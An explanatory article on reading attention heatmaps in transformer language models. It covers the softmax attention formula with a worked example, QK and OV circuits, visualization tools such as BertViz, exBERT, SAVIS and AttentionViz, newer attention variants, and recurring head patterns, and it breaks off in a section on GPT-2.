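# Reading attention heatmaps, attention animations and token trajectories in transformer language models

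## What does an attention heatmap show?

An attention heatmap shows how a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, moves information between the words of a text. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel and copy information from some positions in the text to others. For every pair of positions, a head computes the share of attention that the first position gives to the second, as a number between 0 and 1. The heatmap displays these numbers as a grid of colours. Researchers use heatmaps to guess what a head does, and teachers use them to explain how transformers work. Some tools animate the grids while the model writes, and others combine them with views that follow a single word through the layers.

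The grid shows one intermediate result of a longer computation. A reader needs to know the steps before and after that result to judge what a bright cell implies.

### From text to vectors

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching tool that runs the small language model GPT-2 in a web browser. It gives the example phrase "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens: "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". Each space belongs to the token after it. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

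The model then keeps one running vector at each position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds its output back in. The value of the stream after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer consists of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Only the heads carry information from one position to another. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state at each position into probabilities for the next token.

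Each layer adds to the residual stream, so what one layer writes stays there until another layer deletes it. The hidden state at "powers" can therefore also hold information about "Data", which is partly why Elhage and colleagues prefer the term "residual stream" to the older "embedding". A heatmap column labeled "Data" stands for the position where "Data" entered the model. In later layers, the vector at that position may hold much more than the word itself, including information about later words if the model is bidirectional.

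A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents one recognisable property, such as the text being in French. Researchers find features by training a dictionary, for example a sparse autoencoder, which expresses each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

### The attention formula

Each head owns three matrices of learned numbers. It multiplies the hidden state at every position by each of them and so obtains three shorter vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The query at one position serves as a search term, the keys are what the head compares it with, and the values are the content that the head passes on. The position that supplies the query is the query position, and a position that supplies a key is a key position. (Elhage and colleagues write "destination" and "source" for the same two roles.)

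The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here Q holds the queries and K holds the keys, one per row, and d is the length of a query vector, which is 64 in the original transformer and in GPT-2 small. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large where the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d gives the attention scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row. This gives the attention pattern A, a square matrix of attention weights that a heatmap shows in colour. The weights are never negative, and each row sums to 1.

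Dividing by √d visibly affects the heatmap. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. When d is 64, dot products are typically around 8 in size, and softmax turns gaps that large into weights close to 0 or 1. The researchers suspected that this would make the training signal too weak, so they scaled the dot products down. Without scaling, heads would also tend to produce grids with one bright cell per row and black everywhere else.

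Models that generate text also use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implement it by setting every forbidden score to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, the forbidden positions get a weight of exactly 0, and the weights of the allowed positions sum to 1. The mask is needed because the model learns by predicting each next token, and a position with access to later tokens could copy the answer.

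### One row by hand

Suppose the query at the last of the four tokens above, "powers", has scores of 2, 0, 1 and 0 with the keys at positions one to four. (The scores are invented and have already been divided by √d.) The exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39, e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which total about 12.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08, which add up to 1 before rounding.

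Without the scaling, a head of width 64 would have fed the raw dot products 16, 0, 8 and 0 into the softmax, and the first weight would have been 0.9997.

The four weights form the bottom row of the heatmap below. The other rows also use invented scores: 0 and 0 for the second token, and 1, 0 and 1 for the third. The first token needs no scores.

| Query ↓ / Key → | Data | visualization | em | powers |
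|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | █ 1.00 | | | |
| **visualization** | ▓ 0.50 | ▓ 0.50 | | |
| **em** | ▓ 0.42 | ░ 0.16 | ▓ 0.42 | |
| **powers** | ▓ 0.61 | ░ 0.08 | ▒ 0.22 | ░ 0.08 |

Each row shows where one position draws information from. In the "powers" row, this head takes most from "Data", some from "em" and little from the other two. To see which positions draw on a given one, read down its column. The "Data" column is bright from top to bottom because every position in the example gives it a large share. Cells on the diagonal hold the weight that a position gives to itself. The triangle above the diagonal is empty because of the causal mask, so those blanks are not a finding about the text. BERT, a widely studied model that reads whole sentences and does not generate text from left to right, has no such mask, and its heatmaps fill the entire square.

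Some features of the grid follow from the arithmetic alone. Each row sums to 1, though columns have no fixed total. The top left cell is 1.00 in every head of every causal model because the first position can attend only to itself. Upper rows tend to look brighter than lower ones because they divide the same total among fewer cells. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each cell 0.50 in the second row and 0.001 in the thousandth. A weight of 0.08 is therefore below an even share in row four but far above it in row one thousand.

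The softmax also discards the absolute level of the scores and keeps only their differences, so scores of 2, 0, 1, 0 and scores of −8, −10, −9, −10 produce the same row. The 0.61 on "Data" means that its key matched the query better than the other keys did, but not necessarily well. The weights in a row sum to 1 even when no key matches the query well.

It also helps to check which matrix a grid displays before reading it. The tool by Cho and colleagues shows heatmaps of the raw dot products, the scaled and masked version, and the final weights, one after another. Their paper uses "attention score" for both the similarity of a query and a key and the finished matrix. Here, "score" means the number before the softmax and "weight" means the number after it.

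### Where the picture came from

The heatmap grid is older than the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a network that translated English into French. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole English sentence into one vector of fixed length before producing any French, and they translated long sentences less well. The new model kept a separate vector for each English word. Before producing each French word, it scored all of these vectors with a small network, turned the scores into weights with a softmax and took the weighted sum. Translation researchers already called the matching of source words to target words "alignment", and the weights provided a soft version of it.

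Bahdanau and colleagues printed four of these weight matrices in greyscale, with black for 0 and white for 1. English words run along the horizontal axis and French words down the vertical. Most of the bright cells lie on the diagonal because the two languages mostly keep the same word order, and they leave the diagonal where the order differs. The model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". It put its weight on "Area" first, skipping two words, and then moved back one word at a time. When it produced the "l'" in "l'homme", the weight fell on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun after it.

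These matrices established the layout that most attention heatmaps still use, with one row for each position that receives information. Their weights were originally interpreted as showing how important each source position was for the word being written, but researchers later disputed this interpretation for transformers. A row in the translation matrices is labeled with the word the model was about to write, whereas a row in a GPT-2 heatmap is labeled with the token the model has just read. The prediction at that position is for the next token, so the "powers" row above helps to predict whatever follows "empowers".

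Vaswani and colleagues then removed the recurrent network, which had processed the sentence one word at a time, and used only attention to relate positions. Their base model had six layers on the English side and six on the output side. Each English-side layer used attention once, and each output-side layer used it twice, once over its own earlier words and once over the English sentence. Each use had eight heads, so a single translation produced 144 attention patterns, compared with one in the 2014 model. They said they used several heads because a single head averages over the positions it attends to, which blurs information that separate heads can keep apart.

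"Attention Is All You Need" mentioned easier interpretation as a possible side benefit and closed with pictures of attention. Elhage and colleagues credit these pictures to Llion Jones, one of the paper's authors, and say they were probably the start of this line of work. In one picture, several heads in the fifth layer link the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. Another shows two heads with very sharp attention from the word "its", "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", or working out what a pronoun refers to. The word "apparently" is appropriate because the evidence consists of selected examples, and the authors did not disable the heads to see whether the translation got worse.

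### Where to look and what to copy

The weights are only half of what a head does. Once it has them, the head forms the weighted sum of the value vectors. For the fourth token in the example this is

$$r_4 = 0.61\,v_1 + 0.08\,v_2 + 0.22\,v_3 + 0.08\,v_4$$

and the head multiplies the result by a further learned matrix, the output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at position four. The value vectors appear nowhere in the heatmap, although a heavy weight on a very short value vector adds little to the sum.

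Vaswani and colleagues wrote this last step differently. They joined the results of all heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplied it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this matrix splits into one block per head, so each head in effect has its own output matrix and adds its own contribution to the stream. The two descriptions give identical numbers, but the second justifies looking at one head in isolation, as readers do with a single heatmap.

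They also regrouped the matrices inside a head. Let x_i be the vector that the head reads at position i, and let W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O be the query, key, value and output matrices. The score between positions i and j and the output at position i are then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{T}\,(W_Q^{T}W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad\qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The query and key matrices appear only as the product in the first formula. They form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices appear only as the product in the second formula. They form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions and how that changes the residual stream. An attention heatmap shows only the result of the QK circuit, so two heads with the same heatmap can copy entirely different information.

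Elhage and colleagues found an example in very small models they trained with one attention layer and no MLP. Suppose one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Its QK circuit links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit, starting from "keep", raises both "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word attended to "keep", so the head also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Such errors were frequent in their models. On a heatmap, the "keep" column would be bright in the "in" and "at" rows, but a reader couldn't tell that "mind" or "bay" was involved.

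Although a head always uses both circuits, Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating them separately. They imagine running the model once and recording every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. The QK circuits, which did all the selecting in the first run, have no influence on the second. In a model made only of attention layers, and ignoring a normalisation step that rescales the vectors, the second run computes a linear function of the input tokens, which means that each token makes its own contribution and the contributions are added together.

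The separation is clean for one head with a given input but less clean across layers. A second-layer head computes its queries and keys from a stream that already includes the first-layer heads' outputs, so what an early head copied can change where a later head attends. Elhage and colleagues found this in a two-layer model, where some second-layer heads depended on information that a first-layer head had moved by one position. The heatmap of such a second-layer head shows where it attends, but the reason lies partly in another head's OV circuit.

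### How many cells there are

A model produces one grid per head per layer, so the full set of weights for a text has layers × heads × tokens × tokens cells. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. The four-token phrase therefore has 144 × 4 × 4 = 2,304 cells, and the causal mask leaves 1,440 of them in use. A text of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts, has 144 × 1,024 × 1,024 cells, or about 151 million, with about 76 million on or below the diagonal.

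Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads. The same 1,024 tokens produce about 5.4 billion cells across those heads. Doubling the text quadruples the number of cells in every grid, so a text at the model's limit of 131,072 tokens would produce about 88 trillion cells. Even for GPT-2 small, the grid for one head on a full-length text needs 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at one pixel per cell, which takes up most of a laptop screen, and the model has 143 other heads.

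## How do tools show a head, a layer and a whole model?

No screen can show 144 full grids at a readable size, so every tool for viewing attention leaves something out. Some show one head at a time, some shrink each head to a thumbnail, and others combine many weights into one number. Two tools can therefore give quite different impressions of the same model on the same text.

### Single heads and thumbnails

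*Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, an open-source tool for BERT and GPT-2. Its head view prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each query token on the left to the key tokens on the right. Thicker lines represent larger weights. Each head has its own colour, so a user can overlay several heads. The user can also select a token to see only the lines that start there. The head view keeps every weight of the chosen heads but covers only one layer at a time.

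The model view is a table of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Each thumbnail shows the rough shape of a pattern, such as every token attending to the one before it, but the token labels appear only when the user enlarges it. Even with thumbnails this small, Vig's printed figure covers only 36 of GPT-2's 144 heads, for a text of eight words.

BertViz also has a neuron view, which shows how a single head computes one row of attention weights. It displays the 64 numbers of the query, the 64 numbers of each key, the products of matching numbers, their sum, and the final weight. A reader can see which of the 64 vector positions produced a large weight. None of BertViz's three views shows the value vectors; Vig left that for future work.

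The 2019 examples show what people first hoped to learn from these tools. GPT-2 continued "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" as though the nurse were speaking, but when "He" replaced "She", it continued as though the doctor were speaking. In the head view, one head linked "She" strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor", and Vig suggested that this head might be a source of gender bias. In the model view, he noticed that many heads put all their attention on the first token. He interpreted this as a null pattern that a head produces when the text lacks the feature it responds to. His follow-up paper, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), replaced the model-view example with a search for BERT heads that connect two sentences. These heads have a recognisable cross-hatch shape in the thumbnails.

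The neuron view example showed a GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance. Its query vectors were nearly the same for every token except the first, so the content of the text hardly affected the weights, and a few of the 64 positions in the vectors seemed to cause most of the fading. Vig proposed changing those positions to lengthen or shorten the head's reach, but he didn't try it. He didn't test the gender example with an intervention either. BertViz was good for suggesting hypotheses, but these demonstrations didn't test them.

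### Combining the heads of a layer

A picture of a whole layer needs either one colour per head or a rule for combining the heads. Averaging is a common rule, but it can hide how the heads differ. If one head gives 0.9 of its attention to token A and 0.1 to token B, and another does the reverse, their mean is 0.5 for each token, the same as for two heads that both split their attention evenly.

| Weights of the two heads on (A, B) | Mean | Maximum | Sum |
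|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.9) | (1.0, 1.0) |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.0, 1.0) |

The maximum separates the two cases, but it doesn't show how many heads agree. If one head out of twelve gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, and the other eleven do the reverse, the maximum is 0.9 for both tokens, while the mean is about 0.17 for A and 0.83 for B. Rows of maxima also no longer sum to 1, so a reader can't treat the values as shares of attention.

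The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of heads, so it too hides differences between heads. It also grows as the user selects more heads. A sum of 1.2 in a cell could come from two heads at 0.6 or from twelve heads at 0.1.

*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) displays the summed attention for a chosen token over any set of heads in a layer. To help users check what the sums suggest, it also searches an annotated corpus for the 50 tokens with the most similar vectors and counts their parts of speech and grammatical roles. The search can compare either the tokens' hidden states or only the outputs of the selected heads.

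Their main example was "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city", with "escape" hidden from BERT. Six heads in one layer attended strongly to "din", the direct object of the hidden verb. A search with those six heads mostly turned up objects of prepositions, so the summed weights could mislead a reader into concluding that together the heads find direct objects. Two heads, only one of them among the six, matched direct objects better, though they also picked up determiners such as "the". The same bright cell can fit several grammatical rules, and a reader can't distinguish between them from one sentence. The evidence for this layer is thin because it comes from one sentence and one book, *The Wizard of Oz*. HeadVis, a more recent tool, also shows how a head behaves over many texts.

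### From tokens to sentences

Long documents need a coarser unit than the token. Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models*, present SAVIS, a Python library that gives each pair of sentences a single number, the inter-sentence attention (ISA). They take the maximum over layers, then over all pairs of tokens from the two sentences, and then over heads. The order of the maxima makes no difference, so the rule amounts to

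$$\mathrm{ISA}(S_a, S_b) = \max_{l,\,h}\ \max_{i \in S_a,\ j \in S_b} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

where A is the attention pattern of head h in layer l. (The printed definition also multiplies each weight by a value vector, apparently by mistake, because the result would no longer be a weight.)

For a Wikipedia article of 2,233 tokens, this replaces about 5 million cells per head with one grid of 50 by 50 sentences. Seo and colleagues chose the maximum over the mean to preserve a strong signal from one specialised head. But this also means one stray weight can make a cell bright. For two sentences of 20 tokens each, in a model with 144 heads, the ISA is the largest of 57,600 weights. Longer sentences are more likely to produce a large weight, whether or not they matter more. A bright cell also doesn't show which tokens, head or layer produced it, though SAVIS can open a token-level heatmap for any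 pair of sentences.

Seo and colleagues compared SAVIS with the attention viewers BertViz and Dodrio, and with no visualization. Twenty participants spent 60 minutes on each of two sets of texts: 100 public comments on US environmental policy and 230 Amazon reviews. A language model had rated each text for attitudes such as trust and satisfaction. Participants looked for errors in the ratings and revised the prompt to fix them. Before any revision, the ratings were 77.5% accurate on the comments and 82.5% on the reviews.

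| Tool | Errors found (comments / reviews) | Minutes to identify an error | Final accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVIS | 7.2 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 88.50 / 84.95 |
| BertViz | 5.3 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 86.25 / 83.70 |
| SAVIS + BertViz | 8.8 / 9.0 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 91.75 / 87.72 |
| Dodrio | 6.9 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 8.3 | 87.75 / 84.46 |
| No visualization | 1.5 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 83.13 / 83.10 |

Results with any tool differ greatly from results with no tool, but SAVIS and Dodrio differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy. The paper reports averages without a measure of spread and doesn't explain how participants were assigned to tools, so the small differences may be noise. The study also had no condition with scrambled attention weights, so it can't separate the value of the attention data from the value of an orderly display that lets people click through sentences.

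A case study in the same paper has a similar problem. Public relations practitioners saw an ISA of only 0.06 between a comment's supportive opening sentence and the model's rating. They then asked the model to reason step by step, and average accuracy on the comments rose from 77.5% to 94%. Step-by-step prompting often improves accuracy anyway, so the improvement doesn't confirm that they had read the map correctly.

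### Many texts in one plot

A heatmap shows a head's attention weights for one text. To show a head's behaviour over many sentences, *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots the query and key vectors that determine the weights. One scatterplot holds a head's vectors for 200 sentences, about 10,000 points in all. Where a query lies close to a key, the head would tend to give that pair a large weight. A grid of 144 such plots, one per head, shows the whole model.

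Attention depends on dot products and not on distance, so the plot needs two adjustments. The first moves all the keys by the same vector v, to bring the cloud of keys over the cloud of queries. For a query x and keys y_j, the new scores are

$$\langle x,\, y_j + v\rangle = \langle x, y_j\rangle + \langle x, v\rangle$$

The last term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The other adjustment multiplies all queries by a number c and divides all keys by c, which leaves every dot product unchanged. This helps with GPT-2, where many heads have short queries and long keys or the reverse.

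After these steps, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, so closeness indicates attention well in BERT and less well in GPT-2. Reducing 64 dimensions to two or three also distorts distances, and one expert interviewed by Yeh and colleagues asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?"

The scatterplot doesn't show how keys compete for weight within each row of the attention matrix. A query and a key from different sentences can lie side by side although the head never compared them. Within a sentence, a nearby key gets little weight if another key matches better. In GPT-2, the nearest key may belong to a later token, which the causal mask blocks. The scatterplot shows which tokens a head would match in general, but the user has to open a single sentence to see what the head did there, so AttentionViz links the two views.

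### Colours, cut-offs and missing tokens

The same attention weights can look different under different colour scales. In many heads an attention sink, usually the first token, receives most of the weight in each row, so on a linear scale from 0 to 1 the rest of the heatmap looks black. A logarithmic scale makes the small weights visible, but it also makes the difference between 0.001 and 0.01 look meaningful. Some plotting programs set the top of the colour scale to the largest weight in each heatmap, so the same shade may represent 0.9 in one heatmap and 0.09 in the one beside it.

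A long input can also produce a grid with more cells than the display has pixels. A grid for 2,233 tokens, drawn 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 pixels high, has about five cells per pixel, so the software must average cells or skip some.

Thresholds remove weak connections so that strong ones stand out. For images, AttentionViz has an option to draw an arrow only where the weight exceeds 0.1, because Yeh and colleagues found that drawing every arrow often made the picture unreadable. At most nine cells in a row can pass that threshold. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens gives each a weight of 0.05, so none of its arrows are drawn. For text, the tool instead draws the two largest weights per token, so every token gets two lines, even if the weights are 0.051 and 0.050 and a dozen others are almost as large. Seo and colleagues used an ISA threshold of 0.10 for the public comments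 and 0.25 for the reviews, so a link of 0.20 would count in the comments but not in the reviews.

AttentionViz and similar tools also let users hide the first token. If the tool then rescales the rest of the row to sum to 1, small weights can grow a lot. The "powers" row from the earlier worked example had weights of 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08. Without "Data", the remaining three become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and "em" now looks like the main source. If the first token has a weight of 0.99, rescaling multiplies every other weight by 100. The rescaled row shows the weights the head would have produced if the mask had blocked the first token, but the model never ran that computation.

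Another form of row normalisation divides each row by its largest weight. Every row then has at least one cell at full brightness, and a row that spreads its attention evenly over a thousand tokens looks bright from end to end.

Word-level pictures need a rule for words split into several tokens, such as "empowers", which becomes "em" and "powers". A tool can add the weights going to a word's pieces and average the rows coming from them, so that each row still sums to 1. In the same example, this gives "empowers" a row of 0.52 for "Data", 0.12 for "visualization" and 0.36 for itself. Averaging the incoming weights as well would make words look less important just because they have more pieces. Hoover and colleagues kept the pieces separate in exBERT and copied the word's grammatical labels to each, so a split word can appear more than once in the search results.

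### Getting the weights out

All of these displays need the attention weights, but fast implementations do not keep them. The best-known one, which Dao and colleagues describe in *FlashAttention* (2022), loads keys and values in blocks into the small, fast memory on the graphics chip and computes the exact output there, without writing the full grid of weights to main memory. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the standard method's grows with the square of the length.

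Anyone who wants a heatmap therefore has to switch to a slower mode. Many researchers run open-weight models with the Transformers library from the company Hugging Face. According to the library's *Attention backends* page, the available modes perform the same computation, but only basic attention builds the full matrix in memory. This mode is called "eager", and *Attention Interface* describes it as simple matrix multiplication. The restriction also affects people who don't want heatmaps. In the forum thread *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user of the speech recognition model Whisper wanted a faster mode but also needed the time at which each word was spoken. The option for word times requires the attention weights, which the code for the faster modes did not return.

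Storage soon becomes a problem too. At two bytes per attention weight, all the grids of GPT-2 small for 1,024 tokens take about 300 megabytes. Llama 3.1 70B's take about 10.7 gigabytes, and a text eight times as long needs 64 times as much, or nearly 690 gigabytes. Saving the queries and keys takes less space, since their size grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and a tool can then recompute one head's grid when someone asks for it. Users of closed models, which return only text, can't use either method.

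### Models without a full grid

Many recent models also share keys and values between heads, a design called grouped-query attention. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on an open-weight model from Meta, lists 32 query heads and 2 key-value heads in each of 52 layers. The model still produces 1,664 attention patterns because every query head has its own queries, but each group of 16 query heads shares the same keys and values. An unusual key vector can therefore put a bright column in all 16 grids, and those columns are not 16 independent findings.

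Other changes remove parts of the grid itself. In a sliding-window layer, each position attends only to itself and the W − 1 positions before it. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) gives the weights as

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t^{T}k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=\max(1,\,t-W+1)}^{t}\exp(q_t^{T}k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

for key positions j inside the window. The heatmap is a diagonal band, and the cells outside it have no weight at all. A tool that fills them with zeros gives the impression that the head looked at those tokens and found nothing useful. Brightness is also hard to compare between layers. At the thousandth token, an even share is 0.001 in a layer that covers the whole text and about 0.008 in one with a window of 128.

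| Model | Layers that cover the whole text token by token | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 13 of 52 | window of 2,048 tokens |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7 of 42 | window of 512 tokens |
| ZGCM-1 | 5 of 32 | window of 128 tokens |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 15 of 60 | linear attention |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | none | mostly compressed keys |

For texts shorter than the window, the first three models still produce complete grids. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) from Google DeepMind lists five sliding-window layers for each global layer in every model size except the smallest, which has four. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with a much narrower window, in an open model for mathematics and search.

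Averaging over layers becomes risky in such models. If all seven global layers of Gemma 4 E4B give a distant token a weight of 0.6, the mean over all 42 layers is only 0.1, because the other 35 can't reach it. The choice of global layers also matters. *AnchorCredit* (2026) ran 1,024 responses written by a GPT model through Gemma 4 E4B and used averaged attention to rank reasoning sentences by how strongly they were associated with the output. Agreement was 93.39% with all seven global layers and 81.54% with only the first two. The paper cautions that this measures ranking on fixed texts that Gemma didn't write.

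Linear attention drops the softmax. A linear layer keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates and reads at every token, so it has no row of attention weights to display. Researchers can expand the computation into a token-by-token matrix, but unlike softmax weights, the entries may be negative and don't sum to 1. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have three linear layers for every softmax layer. A full set of heatmaps for the largest model therefore covers only a quarter of its layers.

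The layers without heatmaps affect how to interpret the heatmaps that remain. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) concluded that, in hybrids of this sort, linear attention constructs the query and softmax attention performs the lookup. A heatmap from such a model shows which earlier token the lookup found, but much of the work of constructing the query happened in layers that have no heatmap. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to model training, cites an ablation in which removing the linear layers made a model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, more than 35,000 times worse, while removing the attention layers made it about 82 times worse. The comparison is uneven if the model has three times as many linear layers, but it suggests that most of the computation takes place outside the layers with heatmaps. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) describes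 a different layout, used in Falcon-H1, in which every block runs attention in parallel with another mechanism. Each block has heatmaps, but they cover only one of the two paths.

DeepSeek's 2026 models keep the softmax, but a heatmap column can stand for several tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer that merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into one entry. One kind selects a limited number of entries for each query, while the other compresses more heavily and attends to all of them. In the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 layers select up to 512 entries and 20 layers read a store compressed at 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). A bright cell in one of those 20 layers covers about 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, and the weights can't show which word in it mattered. In the selecting layers, a blank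 cell may mean that a separate scoring component, the indexer, excluded the entry before the softmax.

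## What patterns appear in heads and layers?

Researchers have found the same few shapes in the attention heatmaps of many transformer models. The table describes how each one looks in a causal model.

| Pattern | What a position attends to | Look of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| First token | the start of the text | a bright column at the left edge |
| Diagonal | itself | a bright diagonal |
| Previous token | the token just before it | a bright line one cell below the diagonal |
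| Near-uniform | all earlier tokens about equally | a filled triangle that fades towards the bottom |
| Syntactic relation | a grammatically related word | scattered bright cells that move when the sentence changes |
| Induction | the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one | a line parallel to the diagonal wherever text repeats |

Real heads only approximate these shapes. One of the cleanest is a diagonal head in GPT-2's first layer. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) lists its weights for an eleven-token sentence, and every token's weight on itself is at least 0.968. Many other heads mix two shapes. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes a BERT head that links direct objects to their verbs. Most words are not direct objects, and in their rows most of the weight is on the separator, a special token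 that marks the end of each text.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that GPT-2 small gives 57% of its attention to the first token on average, and that some heads give it more than 97%. In BERT, the separator has a similar role. Clark and colleagues measured 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and found that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators. Each passage has only two, and an even spread would give each about 1/128 of the attention. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. In support of this, they calculated that from layer 5 onwards, small changes to the attention weights on separators would have very little effect on BERT's prediction error.

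BERT also has a bright line above the diagonal, a pattern no causal model can have. Five of BERT's 144 heads put more than half their attention on the next token, and four put more than half on the previous one.

### Sharp rows and diffuse rows

Attention entropy measures how widely a row spreads its weight. For a query position i with weights α over the key positions j, it is

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\ln \alpha_{ij}$$

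in units called nats. A row with all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0. A row that divides its weight evenly among n tokens has an entropy of ln n, the highest possible value.

The "powers" row from the worked example had weights of 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08. Its entropy is about 1.05 nats, and the maximum for four tokens is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Since e^1.05 ≈ 2.9, the row is as diffuse as an even split among roughly three tokens. A sharper row with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17 nats.

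Entropies are comparable only between rows of similar length, because the maximum grows with the length of the row. They also depend on how a researcher treats the first token. Vig and Belinkov leave it out and rescale the remaining weights. Doing the same to the "powers" row lowers its entropy to 0.98, but the maximum for three tokens is 1.10. The row therefore moves from 76% of its maximum to 89%, which makes it look almost even rather than fairly focused.

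In BERT's lower layers, Clark and colleagues found heads that rarely put more than 10% of their attention on any single word. The output of such a head is close to a plain average of the sentence's value vectors. In the last layer, attention from the special token at the start of the text has an average entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as attention spread evenly over about 49 tokens. BERT uses the vector at that position to judge whether two passages belong together, so broad attention makes sense there.

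Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens get the weight. A first-token head, a diagonal head and a previous-token head can all have an entropy near 0, even though they pass on different information.

### BERT heads that follow grammar

Vaswani and colleagues had shown selected sentences in which a head seemed to follow grammar. Clark and colleagues tested this on a large scale, using newspaper text in which linguists had marked each word's grammatical parent, such as the verb that an object belongs to. For every head and every word, they treated the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction and counted how often it was correct.

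Many grammatical relations link neighbouring words, so a head could score well just by attending to a fixed position. Each head was therefore compared with the best fixed-offset rule, such as "always choose the next word". The table gives the best head and the best rule for some of the relations.

| Relation | Best head, % correct | Best fixed offset, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun ("the" → "cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
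| Direct object to verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive to noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject to verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Verb particle to verb | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The direct-object head is right more than twice as often as the best offset rule. The table's highest figure, for particles, is less impressive because always picking the word to the left already finds the verb 91.4% of the time. For nouns that modify nouns, the best head is no better than the best offset rule. No head does well across all relations, so a reader who finds one grammatical head shouldn't expect it to parse the whole sentence.

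One head also links mentions of the same person or thing, such as "she" and an earlier name. It linked a mention to a correct earlier one 65% of the time, compared with 27% for always choosing the nearest mention and 69% for a system of hand-written rules.

Clark and colleagues tested all 144 heads together by training a small classifier to find each word's parent from the attention weights and a standard set of word vectors. It was right for 77% of words, compared with 30% when the attention came from a BERT whose layers had random weights, and 58% for a network that used word vectors and distances without attention. The trained attention patterns therefore contain grammatical information, but none of these tests removed a head to see whether BERT's predictions got worse. Clark and colleagues say they wanted to know what the model had learned, and they count a syntactic head as a finding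 even if the model doesn't always use it.

### Distance and syntax in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov asked how such patterns change with depth. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia sentences through GPT-2 small, left out attention to the first token, and computed two averages for each head:

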